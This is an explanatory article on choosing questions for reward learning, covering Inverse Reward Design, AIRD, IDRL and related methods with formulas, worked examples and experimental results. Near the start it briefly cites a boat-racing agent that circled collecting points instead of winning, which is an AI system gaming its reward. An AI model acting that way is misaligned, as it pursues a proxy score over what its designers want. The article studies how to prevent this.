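# Active Inverse Reward Design and Information Directed Reward Learning: choosing which questions to ask about a reward function

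## Learning a reward function from few questions: the position by 2017

Active Inverse Reward Design (AIRD) and Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) are two methods for choosing which question to ask a person next as a machine learns what that person wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) proposed AIRD, in which a designer chooses between candidate reward functions. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) proposed IDRL, which selects questions only for how well their answers distinguish between the policies that might be best. Both methods build on ideas that existed by the end of 2017.

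### Rewards, policies and the price of an answer

Reinforcement learning trains an agent (a program or robot that acts) to collect as much reward as it can. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state or step. Many versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

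Take a robot on a grid of dirt and grass squares with a target somewhere on it. Its state is the square it stands on, its actions are the four moves, and the reward function might give +1 for the target and −0.2 for a square of grass. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. The path that results is a trajectory, and its return is the total reward along the way:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

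An optimal policy has the highest expected return. The regret of any other policy is how far its expected return falls below that.

All of this takes the reward function as given, but in practice somebody has to write it, and people do this badly. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe a boat-racing game in which the agent circled on the spot collecting points instead of winning the race. The alternative is to treat the true reward, which captures what the person wants, as unknown and learn about it by asking questions. Regret is still measured by the true reward, so a policy can be optimal under the learned reward and have high regret.

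An agent can practise in simulation at little cost, but each question it asks takes a person's time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds on average. The agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. For an Atari game, 5,000 answers took roughly five hours of work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 of computing for a day's training.

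Christiano and colleagues concluded from this that further savings on answers would bring diminishing returns, because the two costs were already comparable. This is an argument against research on choosing questions. It holds for raters on minimum wage judging two-second clips, but much less well when only a specialist, or the one designer who knows what the system is for, can give the answer.

### From answers to a posterior

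Bayesian reward learning starts with a prior, a probability for each possible reward function before anyone has answered anything. It then needs a model of how people answer, because people make mistakes. The common choice makes better options exponentially more likely. If $r(c)$ is the return, under reward function $r$, of the behaviour that option $c$ stands for, the probability that the person picks $c$ from a set $C$ is

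$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) later showed that many kinds of feedback fit this formula, including comparisons, demonstrations, and even switching a robot off. When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0, the person picks at random. With two options whose returns differ by $d$, the person picks the better one with probability 0.75 when $\beta d$ is about 1.1, and with probability 0.9 when it is about 2.2. As $\beta$ approaches infinity, the probability of error approaches zero, and each answer becomes a hard constraint that rules out every reward function under which another option has a higher return.

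The learner then applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the observed answer under that function, then rescales the results to sum to one. This posterior becomes the prior for the next question.

A wrong $\beta$ harms learning. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and the person's answers favour the right one 75% of the time, but the learner assumes 90%. After two answers favouring the same reward function, the learner gives it a probability of 0.988, when 0.9 would be correct. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating $\beta$ is particularly harmful, and that inferring it from the answers helps. Christiano and colleagues used a cruder safeguard. They assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people still make mistakes even when one clip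 is far better than the other.

Many reward functions also lead to the same best policy, and no number of answers removes this limit. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Doubling every reward does not change the best policy. Neither does potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel, except for a constant that depends only on the starting state, so every policy from that state gains or loses the same amount.

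Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that ambiguity about the reward function is harmless exactly when all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended use. Someone who only wants the best policy for one environment can therefore stop well before the reward function itself is known. The ambiguity can matter if the environment changes, because two reward functions with the same best policy in one environment can have different best policies in another.

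### What an answer is worth

To rank possible questions, a method needs a measure of what it expects to learn from each. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and for probabilities $p_i$ it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and a million equally likely reward functions have about 20. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that a choice between two options carries at most 1 bit. Even a flawless respondent would therefore need to answer at least 20 comparisons to single out one reward function from that million, and could need to answer far more if the comparisons were badly chosen.

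The information gain of a question is the expected drop in entropy from hearing the answer. Computed directly, this is laborious: for every candidate question and every possible answer, the learner has to update the posterior and measure its entropy. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used the symmetry of the quantity to turn the calculation round. Write $y$ for the answer, $q$ for the question and $D$ for the answers so far. Then

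$$\text{gain}(q) = H[y \mid q, D] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P(r \mid D)}\, H[y \mid q, r]$$

In words, it is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the entropy the answer would still have, on average, if the reward were known. Both entropies are over the answer, which for a comparison has two possible values, so the learner needs no trial updates.

A small example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose two reward functions, A and B, are equally likely, and the person would answer "yes" to a question with probability 0.9 if A is true and 0.1 if B is true. The overall chance of "yes" is one half, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. Even if the true reward function were known, the answer would still have an entropy of about 0.47 bits. Subtracting this from 1 bit gives an information gain of about 0.53 bits.

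Now take a question that the person would answer "yes" with probability one half under both A and B. The predicted answer again has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the reward would leave that entropy at 1 bit, so the gain is zero and the learner would learn nothing about the reward from the answer.

The gain also depends on $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ in the 90/10 question changes the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, which cuts the gain from 0.53 to about 0.19 bits. A learner that overestimates how reliably the person answers will therefore also overestimate how much it can learn from its questions.

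Houlsby and colleagues discuss a method that chooses questions only by the entropy of the predicted answer. In classification, it repeatedly selects noisy points or points near the decision boundary, where the answer is unpredictable for reasons unrelated to what the learner needs to find out. Subtracting the remaining entropy corrects this and also favours questions that people can answer with confidence.

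Finding the best whole sequence of questions by this measure is computationally intractable in general, so in practice a method picks the best single question, gets the answer and repeats. Houlsby and colleagues cite proofs that this greedy approach can come close to the best sequence.

The other qualification is that a question can yield information that doesn't help with the final decision. Houlsby and colleagues contrast information gain with decision theory, which would choose the question that most reduces the expected loss from that decision. They prefer information gain partly because the loss may be unknown or very hard to compute. In reward learning, the loss has a known form, regret, which weakens the case for ignoring it. Their paper also describes a compromise, which is to compute information gain only for the unknowns that matter.

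### Inverse Reward Design

The methods described so far infer the true reward from people's choices between behaviours. Inverse Reward Design (IRD), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, infers it from something designers produce anyway, a hand-written reward function. IRD treats this function as a proxy reward and interprets it as evidence about the true reward, given the environment the designer had in mind.

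Their example is the robot on the grid. Alice, its designer, expects grass, dirt and a target, and writes a proxy reward function that works well on such maps. The robot then meets lava, which Alice did not account for, and if it follows her reward function exactly, it may drive straight in. But a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on every map Alice considered, so her proxy is no evidence that lava is safe.

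The formal assumption is that designers tend to pick proxies that lead to good behaviour in training, as judged by the true reward. For a proxy $\tilde r$, a true reward $r^*$ and a training environment $\tilde M$,

$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)\,]\big)$$

where $\xi$ is a trajectory and $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde r, \tilde M)$ is the behaviour that the proxy produces. It is the answer model from before, with proxies as the options and the true return of the resulting behaviour as the value of each. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over true rewards.

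The constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is hard to compute, because it requires solving a planning problem for every proxy that Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other learns from $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour that Alice's proxy produces, as if she had given them herself.

The robot drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and planned for the worst case among them. Planning for the average would have ignored the uncertainty, since it is equivalent to planning with a single averaged reward. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps had 5% lava. When the robot had a direct indicator for each terrain, it avoided lava reliably. In a harder version, it received only 50 noisy numbers per square, none of them an indicator for lava. The results were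 much the same when the proxy was a linear function of those numbers, but they got worse for every method when the proxy relied on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The experiments used only simulated designers, so they tested the inference but not whether real designers err in the way the formula assumes.

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, including an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the key to doing better.

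A more serious problem is that a single proxy reveals little. Suppose that three behaviours are possible in training. One reward function gives them returns of 3, 2 and 0, and another gives 3, 0 and 2. Alice writes a proxy that produces the behaviour worth 3. With one proxy for each behaviour and $\beta = 1$, the formula gives that choice a probability of about 0.71 under both reward functions, so her choice does not change the odds between them. Her proxy is evidence about which behaviour she thinks is best in that environment, but not about how she ranks the others. That ranking matters when the robot reaches a place where her favourite option is unavailable. Mindermann and colleagues took this limitation as the starting point for AIRD.

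### How methods picked questions in 2017

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, did choose their questions actively, and used a different yardstick from information gain. Their system showed a person two trajectories, for instance of a car in traffic, and asked which was better. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, set out the method, which goes by the name of volume removal. The reward is a weighted sum of features of the trajectory, and the learner keeps a distribution over the weights $w$. An answer $I$ multiplies the probability of each $w$ by $p(I \mid w)$, which is at most 1, so before rescaling some of the total disappears. The method picks the pair of trajectories for which this loss is largest even if the less helpful answer comes back:

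$$\max_{\text{pairs}}\; \min\big\{\mathbb{E}[1 - p(I \mid w)],\; \mathbb{E}[1 - p(-I \mid w)]\big\}$$

Sadigh and colleagues reported that their method converged faster in simulated driving than methods that did not choose their questions actively, and they then ran a user study. But their measure, volume removal, gives both questions about A and B a score of exactly one half, even though one is worth 0.53 bits and the other is worth nothing. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) later proved that showing the person two identical trajectories achieves the maximum possible score. A less extreme example is a household robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. They concluded that volume removal works in practice because the search usually fails to find the maximum and settles on a more informative question instead.

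Christiano and colleagues used neural networks, for which they could not compute an exact posterior. Instead, they trained a small ensemble of reward predictors, three by default, each on a different resampling of the answers. For every comparison they sent to a rater, they drew about ten candidate pairs of clips, had each network predict which clip the rater would prefer, and kept the pairs on which the predictions varied most. If the networks predict probabilities, this avoids a problem with volume removal, which can choose questions that the rater would answer at random. Networks that all predict 50/50 agree with each other, so such pairs are not selected. However, three networks approximate a posterior only roughly, and the method gives full weight to their disagreement even where it makes no difference to the best policy. IDRL was designed to avoid wasting questions in this way.

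With 700 human answers, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, and 900 answers, given in under an hour, taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is hard to credit the choice of questions for these results, because some tasks went better when Christiano and colleagues picked questions at random. They called their selection method a "crude approximation", wrote that questions should ideally be chosen by the expected value of the information they would provide, and left that to future work.

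## 2018: asking the designer to choose between reward functions

Mindermann and colleagues chose AIRD's questions by information gain, and they had the designer, Alice, compare reward functions instead of video clips. She gets a short menu of reward functions, looks at what the agent does under each one in the training environment, and picks the best. The learner treats her pick as a proxy reward and updates its posterior with the IRD formula, except that her options are the reward functions on the menu instead of every proxy she could have written.

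### Why a short menu helps

Their example is an assistant that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid a red-eye (overnight) flight. For her, the best ticket in the training environment is a nonstop flight for 7 dollars. Her first reward function penalises only price, and the agent buys a worse ticket for 6 dollars. She adds a penalty of 5 per stop, the agent buys the nonstop, and she stops there. She forgets to penalise red-eyes because the agent never wrongly picked one in training. On the next set of flights, it buys a cheap red-eye that she didn't want.

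IRD alone can't fix this, because Alice could have written the same proxy whether she hates red-eyes or doesn't care about them. AIRD asks her to choose between two reward functions that both give stops a weight of zero, so the nonstop gets no credit for being nonstop. Under one, the agent buys the 6-dollar red-eye, and under the other, it buys a daytime flight for 8 dollars. Alice would rather have neither flight, but she has to choose, and choosing the reward function that buys the more expensive one shows that she minds red-eyes.

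The difference is large in principle. Suppose Alice never makes mistakes and there are 100 proxies with distinct values to her. A free choice among them has 100 possible outcomes, so it carries at most 6.6 bits, and asking again only produces the same answer. Pairwise choices can recover the complete ordering of the proxies, which has 100! possible outcomes, or about 525 bits. Singling out one true reward among a million takes only 20. (An Alice who sometimes errs would give away a little more under repeated free choice, because her mistakes tend towards her second favourite.)

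How much one answer is worth depends on $\beta$. The following calculation is a constructed illustration, not a result from the paper. Suppose that the two flights have equal stops, that each dollar counts as −1, and that the red-eye penalty is either 0 or 3 dollars with equal odds. The daytime flight is then worth 2 less than the red-eye if the penalty is 0, and 1 more if it is 3. The answer model gives these values:

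| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the day flight if the penalty is 0 | 0.27 | below 0.001 |
| Chance of choosing the day flight if the penalty is 3 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| Information gain | 0.09 bits | 0.97 bits |
| Probability of the penalty after she picks the day flight | 0.70 | above 0.999 |
| Probability of the penalty after she picks the red-eye | 0.34 | 0.007 |

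At $\beta = 5$, one answer is almost enough for the learner to determine whether the penalty exists. At $\beta = 0.5$, if the penalty does exist, the learner would need about a dozen independent answers of this kind, on average, to become 95% sure of it.

### How AIRD builds a question

The learner starts with a large set of possible true rewards and a prior over them, which was uniform in the experiments. It also draws a much smaller pool of proxies at random. Many reward functions share the same best policy, which makes rewards harder to infer but also lets the learner discard most proxies and still keep most of the behaviours they would have produced.

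It then plans once for each proxy in the pool and stores sample trajectories. This step takes the most computation, and it happens before Alice is asked any questions. To evaluate a proxy's behaviour under a candidate true reward $r^*$, the learner only has to compute $r^*$ on the stored trajectories. AIRD also avoids IRD's computationally demanding sum over every possible proxy, because it sums only over the options on the menu.

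AIRD scores a menu by its information gain about the whole reward function, including parts that never affect the best policy.

A pool of 100 proxies contains more than 75 million menus of five, too many to score, so AIRD builds the menu greedily. It starts with a random proxy, tries adding each of the others, keeps the one that gives the highest gain, and continues until the menu is full, which takes about 400 evaluations for a menu of five. After Alice answers, AIRD builds a new menu the same way. The true reward doesn't have to be in the pool, because the pool only limits what the learner can ask.

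### Sliders, and rewards that are not linear

Two reward functions that differ on 20 weights can be hard to compare, even with their behaviours side by side. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second type of question, the feature query, in which the learner fixes most of the weights and lets Alice set the remaining few. The researchers imagined an interface with sliders, where she moves a weight and watches the behaviour change.

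The fixed weights determine which behaviours the sliders can reach, just as a zero weight on stops made the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights reachable. AIRD picks the free features greedily. It tunes the fixed weights by gradient descent through a differentiable planner, after a small random search for a good starting point. To calculate the gain, it treats each slider as having only a few positions, with nine for a single slider, five each for two, and three each for three. Even the most computationally demanding settings took only a few seconds per question on one GPU.

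Both kinds of question use linear proxies (weighted sums of features), but the true reward can be more complicated. This works because the update uses only the behaviour that a proxy produces and what that behaviour is worth under each candidate true reward. For example, suppose Alice minds a red-eye only when there is also a layover. She takes the red-eye to save 2 dollars when both flights are nonstop, but pays the extra 2 dollars to avoid the red-eye when both have one stop. No linear reward function is consistent with both choices, so if the learner's candidate true rewards include some with interactions between features, the update shifts probability to those.

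Sadigh and colleagues had asked about trajectories. Mindermann and colleagues gave three reasons for asking about reward functions instead: the space of rewards is usually smaller and better organised, a slider covers many reward functions at once, and a trajectory that is optimal for some reward is easier to understand than a random one. The third reason is the most persuasive for plain menus, but it supports choosing trajectories well rather than asking about reward functions. If Alice judges a menu only by watching the behaviours, she is already comparing trajectories.

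### The experiments

The tests used two simulated domains. In the flight domain, the agent picks one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random features. The other domain is a 10 by 10 grid with walls and 20 objects, some "hot" and some "cold", and the agent should end up near the hot objects and away from the cold ones. A simulated designer answered 20 questions about a single training environment. The agent then used the average reward under its posterior to plan in 100 unseen test environments, and Mindermann and colleagues measured its regret. Knowledge of suboptimal behaviours matters in new environments, because a new set of flights may not contain Alice's favourite kind.

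Active Inverse Reward Design first tested menus chosen at random, to isolate the effect of menu size. In this setup, full IRD is a menu that contains every proxy. For this comparison, the paper cut the set of possible rewards from a million to 10,000 so that it could compute IRD exactly, and it repeated IRD 20 times, although a designer would normally write only one proxy. The large menus did better on the first question, but after as few as five questions, a smaller menu had lower regret than full IRD, even though its contents were random.

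With a million possible rewards and menus of five, active selection clearly beat random menus, and its advantage grew over time. This makes sense because little uncertainty remains late in the process, and a random question is unlikely to address it. The greedy menus also did as well as the best of 10,000 random menus and took far less time to find. For a single slider, choosing both the free feature and the fixed weights gave the best results, though choosing only the free feature also worked well.

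The most surprising result was that questions about linear rewards were enough to infer true rewards with quadratic terms, even though 20 features produce hundreds of such terms. Feature queries again beat both random questions and full IRD. When the learner wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, its posterior still narrowed, but regret on the test environments stayed high. A learner can therefore become very sure of a wrong reward function, and this error can't be detected from the entropy that AIRD tries to reduce.

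### Simulated designers and real ones

The simulated designer drew its answers from the same formula that the learner used to interpret them, with $\beta = 0.5$ in both, so the learner had a perfect model of the designer. The designer was also more reliable than one might expect from $\beta = 0.5$, because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the size of the returns. With weights between −9 and 9 on 20 standard normal features, the values of two random flights typically differ by around 30, compared with 1 or 2 in the ticket example. On that scale, the designer would err more than 10% of the time on only about one random pair in ten.

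Mindermann and colleagues warned that $\beta$ may need tuning to each application, since too low a value wastes answers and too high a value overfits. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* explains why setting $\beta$ too high is worse than setting it too low. If the person never errs, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones whatever $\beta$ the learner assumes. Once the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. In the bottom row of the table above, one mistake leaves the real penalty with a probability of 0.34 at $\beta = 0.5$, but under 0.01 at $\beta = 5$. The same paper recommends guessing low when in doubt. Inferring $\beta$ took 20 extra answers per person, as many as an entire AIRD run, about reward functions the person already knew.

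There was no user study either, so nobody had shown that designers can choose well between reward functions. In a later study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between two reward functions on behalf of an expert, whose ranking of 12 trajectories they could consult. They picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. When they were given a score for how well each function agreed with the expert's ranking, they picked the better function 93% of the time, and 95% when they were given a plot as well. If the two options are equally likely beforehand, an answer that is right 93% of the time carries about ten times as much information as one that is right 65% of the time.

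These practitioners didn't see what an agent would do under each reward function, as Alice can in AIRD. *ICPL* (2024) comes closer to that, because people ranked videos of agents trained on reward functions that a language model had written. With their feedback, the method did better than a version without feedback on three of five simulated robot tasks, and about as well as a version with simulated feedback or slightly worse. The experimenters had left out a robot dog that had to follow random commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was obeying. So watching the behaviour can help when people can judge it by eye.

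### Changing the environment

Mindermann and colleagues also acknowledged that, even with better answers, the agent cannot learn about features missing from the training environment. If that environment has no lava, every reward function on every menu produces lava-free behaviour. Alice's choices are then equally likely whatever lava is worth to her, so the posterior for lava's weight is the same as the prior. With a prior spread evenly from −9 to 9, the average weight is about zero, and an agent that plans with the average treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had made their robot plan for the worst case instead. Mindermann and colleagues hoped to design the environments actively as well, and three later methods vary the environment in different ways.

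*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) lets the designer choose any reward function, as in IRD, but selects which environment to ask about. The designer starts with a reward function that works in the environments seen so far. The method samples new environments, computes the information gain about the true reward for each, and shows the designer the most informative one. The designer then revises the reward function or writes a separate one for that environment. If the designer adds a feature along the way, the learner reinterprets all the earlier proxy rewards in the larger feature space.

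He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car merging into the left lane among other cars and obstacles. With simulated designers, it led to lower regret than picking environments at random or picking the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). It tended to find cases where the current reward function failed, including a fairly empty road on which the car crashed. In a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, it also produced reward functions with the fewest violations, such as collisions or leaving the road. For an earlier workshop version (He and Dragan, 2020), they ran a smaller human test in which they answered the questions themselves without knowing which method had produced them.

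The designer here again writes whole reward functions, and each one mainly reveals which behaviour is best in its environment. The information that AIRD got by varying its menus must therefore come from varying the environments. He and Dragan also note that the method works best when the development environments include everything the car will meet later, so someone must already have put hazards such as lava into the simulator.

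*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) instead uses environments the agent encounters during deployment. The agent collects these into batches, and the designer chooses from AIRD menus of reward functions for each batch. Until the reward is clear, the agent plans cautiously, for instance by subtracting the variance of the possible rewards from their average. In simulated 12 by 12 grids, this method found the true reward after 10 to 30 updates, depending on the size and number of batches, or about 40 when each batch introduced new features. AIRD on a single environment came close to optimal behaviour after about 50 updates but never identified the reward completely.

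Each update needs its own answer because the designer answers every menu once per environment, so one menu for a batch of ten environments requires ten answers. When Liampas tried a single answer for the whole batch, the posterior no longer settled on one reward function. The comparison may also make the batch method look better than it is, since both sides selected menus with a method that took less computation than the best ones in the AIRD paper. As with AIRD, all the answers were simulated. While the agent was still unsure, the safe routes it chose out of caution earned much less reward.

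*Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) describes CRED, a method that searches for the environment and the comparison together. CRED draws varied reward functions from the posterior, plans the best trajectory for each, and selects the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. An outer search changes the environment, for example by turning grass into gravel, to find where such a pair would be most informative. CRED keeps AIRD's advantage that every option is optimal for some reward function, but the person sees only trajectories and doesn't have to read weights. With 10 simulated users, CRED's shortfall in reward on test environments was 84% smaller than the best competing method's in a grid world, and 97% smaller on street maps.

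A later version of *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes a test with people, which AIRD lacked. It asked 25 people six questions per task. The median correlation between the learned and the intended reward was 0.97 for a robot carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.78 for a delivery robot. Questions made from random trajectories in randomly varied environments gave 0.75 and 0.57, although the difference in accuracy on the table task was not statistically significant. People also found CRED's questions easier to answer. Participants were told what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, so the study tested whether people can express a known preference through these questions. It did not test whether the questions would remind someone like Alice of a preference she had forgotten, and the 2025 version explicitly assumes that the robot already knows which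 features matter.

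## 2021: asking only what separates the best policies

AIRD scores a question by how much its answer would reveal about the whole reward function. Lindner and colleagues objected that much of this information never affects what the agent should do. Their example is a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know yet. The robot can make only four moves on a grid with walls, more food is always better, and the person will rate any food on request. Only two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other collects the corn. A learner that tries to learn all the rewards equally well asks about all four foods, although the ratings of the apple and the corn would be enough to choose the best route.

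Lindner and colleagues call the criterion they were arguing against information gain on the reward (IGR), and they used it as their main baseline.

### Two earlier methods with a similar aim

Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, had a robot ask a person for numerical ratings of its attempts at a task. They argued that the robot should ask only if the rating could change its policy. Their score, expected policy divergence (EPD), starts from the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the robot would move to next without another rating. For an attempt $o$, the method supposes a rating $R$, updates the reward model, and computes the policy $\pi^*$ that the robot would move to instead:

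$$\text{EPD}(o) = \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If no attempt scores above a threshold, the robot doesn't ask.

On a simulated arm with five joints, EPD earned about as much reward, with fewer ratings, as a standard rule that requests ratings for attempts likely to beat the best one so far. Under the standard rule, requests for ratings continued after the policy had stopped improving. On the task of swinging a simulated pendulum upright, EPD needed less than half as many ratings. A real robot then learned the swing in all three trials, from about eight ratings on average, although Daniel and colleagues gave those ratings themselves.

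EPD measures how much the policy changes, not how much it improves. An answer that switches the robot from one route to a very different one of nearly equal value gets a high score but barely improves the policy. The method also takes a lot of computation, because scoring each candidate question requires computing a new policy for each hypothetical answer.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, worked with comparisons between paths. They drew 3,000 random sets of reward weights for a driving task and compared each with the true weights. The errors in the weights spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting behaviour fell into a few clusters, because many different weights lead to the same path. Their method therefore looks for two weight vectors, $w^P$ and $w^Q$, that are both still plausible and whose best paths do badly under each other's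 weights. It maximises

$$P(w^P \mid D)\,P(w^Q \mid D)\,\big[r(w^P, w^Q) + r(w^Q, w^P)\big]$$

where $r(w^P, w^Q)$ is the cost of the best path for $w^P$, judged by $w^Q$, divided by the lowest cost possible under $w^Q$. The person then chooses between the two paths.

With four features, this maximum-regret rule did about as well as information gain on the weights, and with more features it did better. In a task where a robot had to seek or avoid 18 areas, nearly every run found the best path within five questions, while the information-gain method's paths still had costs about 15% above the best, on average, after eight. The rule's questions were also easier to answer, because it favours paths that differ a lot in cost. In the four-feature driving task, the simulated person gave the right answer with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for the information-gain questions. The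 rule's main restriction is that it can only compare complete paths that are each optimal for some reward function, so it can't be used to ask for a rating or about part of a path.

### How IDRL chooses a question

Lindner and colleagues rejected the obvious response to this objection, which is to pick the question with the highest information gain about which policy is optimal. First, it requires a probability for every possible policy, and a grid of 100 squares with five actions has about $10^{70}$ deterministic policies. Second, it ignores how much the policies differ in return. If two routes are equally likely to be the best, learning which one is best gives 1 bit of information, whether the difference in their returns is tiny or huge.

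IDRL instead asks about the difference in return between two particular policies. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a reward function at random from the posterior and find a policy that is optimal for it. Do this several times (five in most of the experiments) to get a set of candidate policies. This way of sampling is called Thompson sampling, and it produces a policy about as often as the posterior says that policy is the best.
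2. For each pair of candidates, compute the posterior over the difference between their returns, and keep the pair for which this difference is most uncertain:
$$\pi_1, \pi_2 \in \arg\max_{\pi, \pi'} H\big[G(\pi) - G(\pi') \mid D\big]$$
3. Out of the available questions, pick the one with the highest information gain about that difference:
$$q^* \in \arg\max_{q} I\big(G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2);\, (q, y) \mid D\big)$$
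4. Ask the question and update the posterior with the answer.

At the end, the agent trains a policy on the average reward under the posterior.

A rating of the cherry would make the return of each route easier to predict, but IDRL gives it no credit because it shifts both estimates by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged. IDRL can score many kinds of question, including a rating of one state, a rating of a clip or a comparison of two clips, as long as the reward model can predict the answer.

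### The Gaussian case, with the four foods

The exact version of IDRL models the reward as a Gaussian process, so the rewards of any set of states have a joint Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A function called the kernel determines how much knowing one state's reward helps predict another's.

Let $f^\pi$ be the vector of how often policy $\pi$ is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return of $\pi$ is then $f^\pi \cdot r$, where $r$ is the vector of rewards. The expected returns of two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ differ by $v \cdot r$, where $v = f^{\pi_1} - f^{\pi_2}$. If the rewards are jointly Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, this difference is also Gaussian, because it is a weighted sum of them. Its mean is $v \cdot \mu$ and its variance is $v^\top \Sigma v$.

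The entropy of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e \sigma^2)$, which rises with the variance, so the most uncertain pair is the one with the largest $v^\top \Sigma v$. The entropy before the answer is the same for every question, so the question with the highest information gain is the one whose answer leaves the smallest variance.

Suppose the answer is a weighted sum of rewards, $c \cdot r$, plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. The standard formula for conditioning a Gaussian gives the variance that remains:

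$$v^\top \Sigma v \;-\; \frac{(v^\top \Sigma c)^2}{c^\top \Sigma c + \sigma_n^2}$$

The answer doesn't appear in this expression, so the learner can compute how much each question will reduce the variance before asking it, without averaging over possible answers.

In the food example, if the foods are listed in the order apple, corn, cherry and pear, then $v = (1, -1, 0, 0)$. As an illustration that isn't from the paper, assume that their rewards are independent with variance 1 and that answers are exact. The variance of the difference between the apple and corn rewards is then 2 before any questions are asked. For a Gaussian model with equally noisy answers, IGR picks the question whose answer has the highest variance. The last column shows this variance for each question.

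| Question | Variance of the difference afterwards | Variance of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the apple | 1 | 1 |
| Rating of the corn | 1 | 1 |
| Rating of the cherry | 2 | 1 |
| Rating of the pear | 2 | 1 |
| Apple minus corn | 0 | 2 |
| Cherry minus pear | 2 | 2 |

IGR scores the four single-food questions equally. If it breaks ties at random, it needs 3.3 ratings on average to cover both the apple and the corn, while IDRL needs two. Allowing questions about differences between two foods doesn't help IGR, because it scores "cherry minus pear" as highly as "apple minus corn", even though only the second would settle the choice at once.

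IDRL can still select a query about a food that neither route collects. If the pear's and apple's rewards had a correlation of 0.5, a rating of the pear would cut the variance from 2 to 1.75.

A person comparing two foods usually says which is better, not by how much. For rewards between 0 and 1, Lindner and colleagues assume that the person picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $(1 + r(a) - r(b))/2$. If picking $a$ counts as +1 and picking $b$ as −1, the average answer equals the difference in reward, $r(a) - r(b)$. They treat each answer's deviation from that average as Gaussian noise. The noise is large. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, the person picks the better food only 60% of the time.

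The formula for choosing the pair also ignores the mean, because it uses only variance. IDRL may therefore choose a pair in which one policy is almost certainly better, just because the size of its lead is uncertain. Thompson sampling mostly prevents this, since a policy that is almost certainly worse will rarely be optimal for a sampled reward function, but it only works while the candidate policies are up to date.

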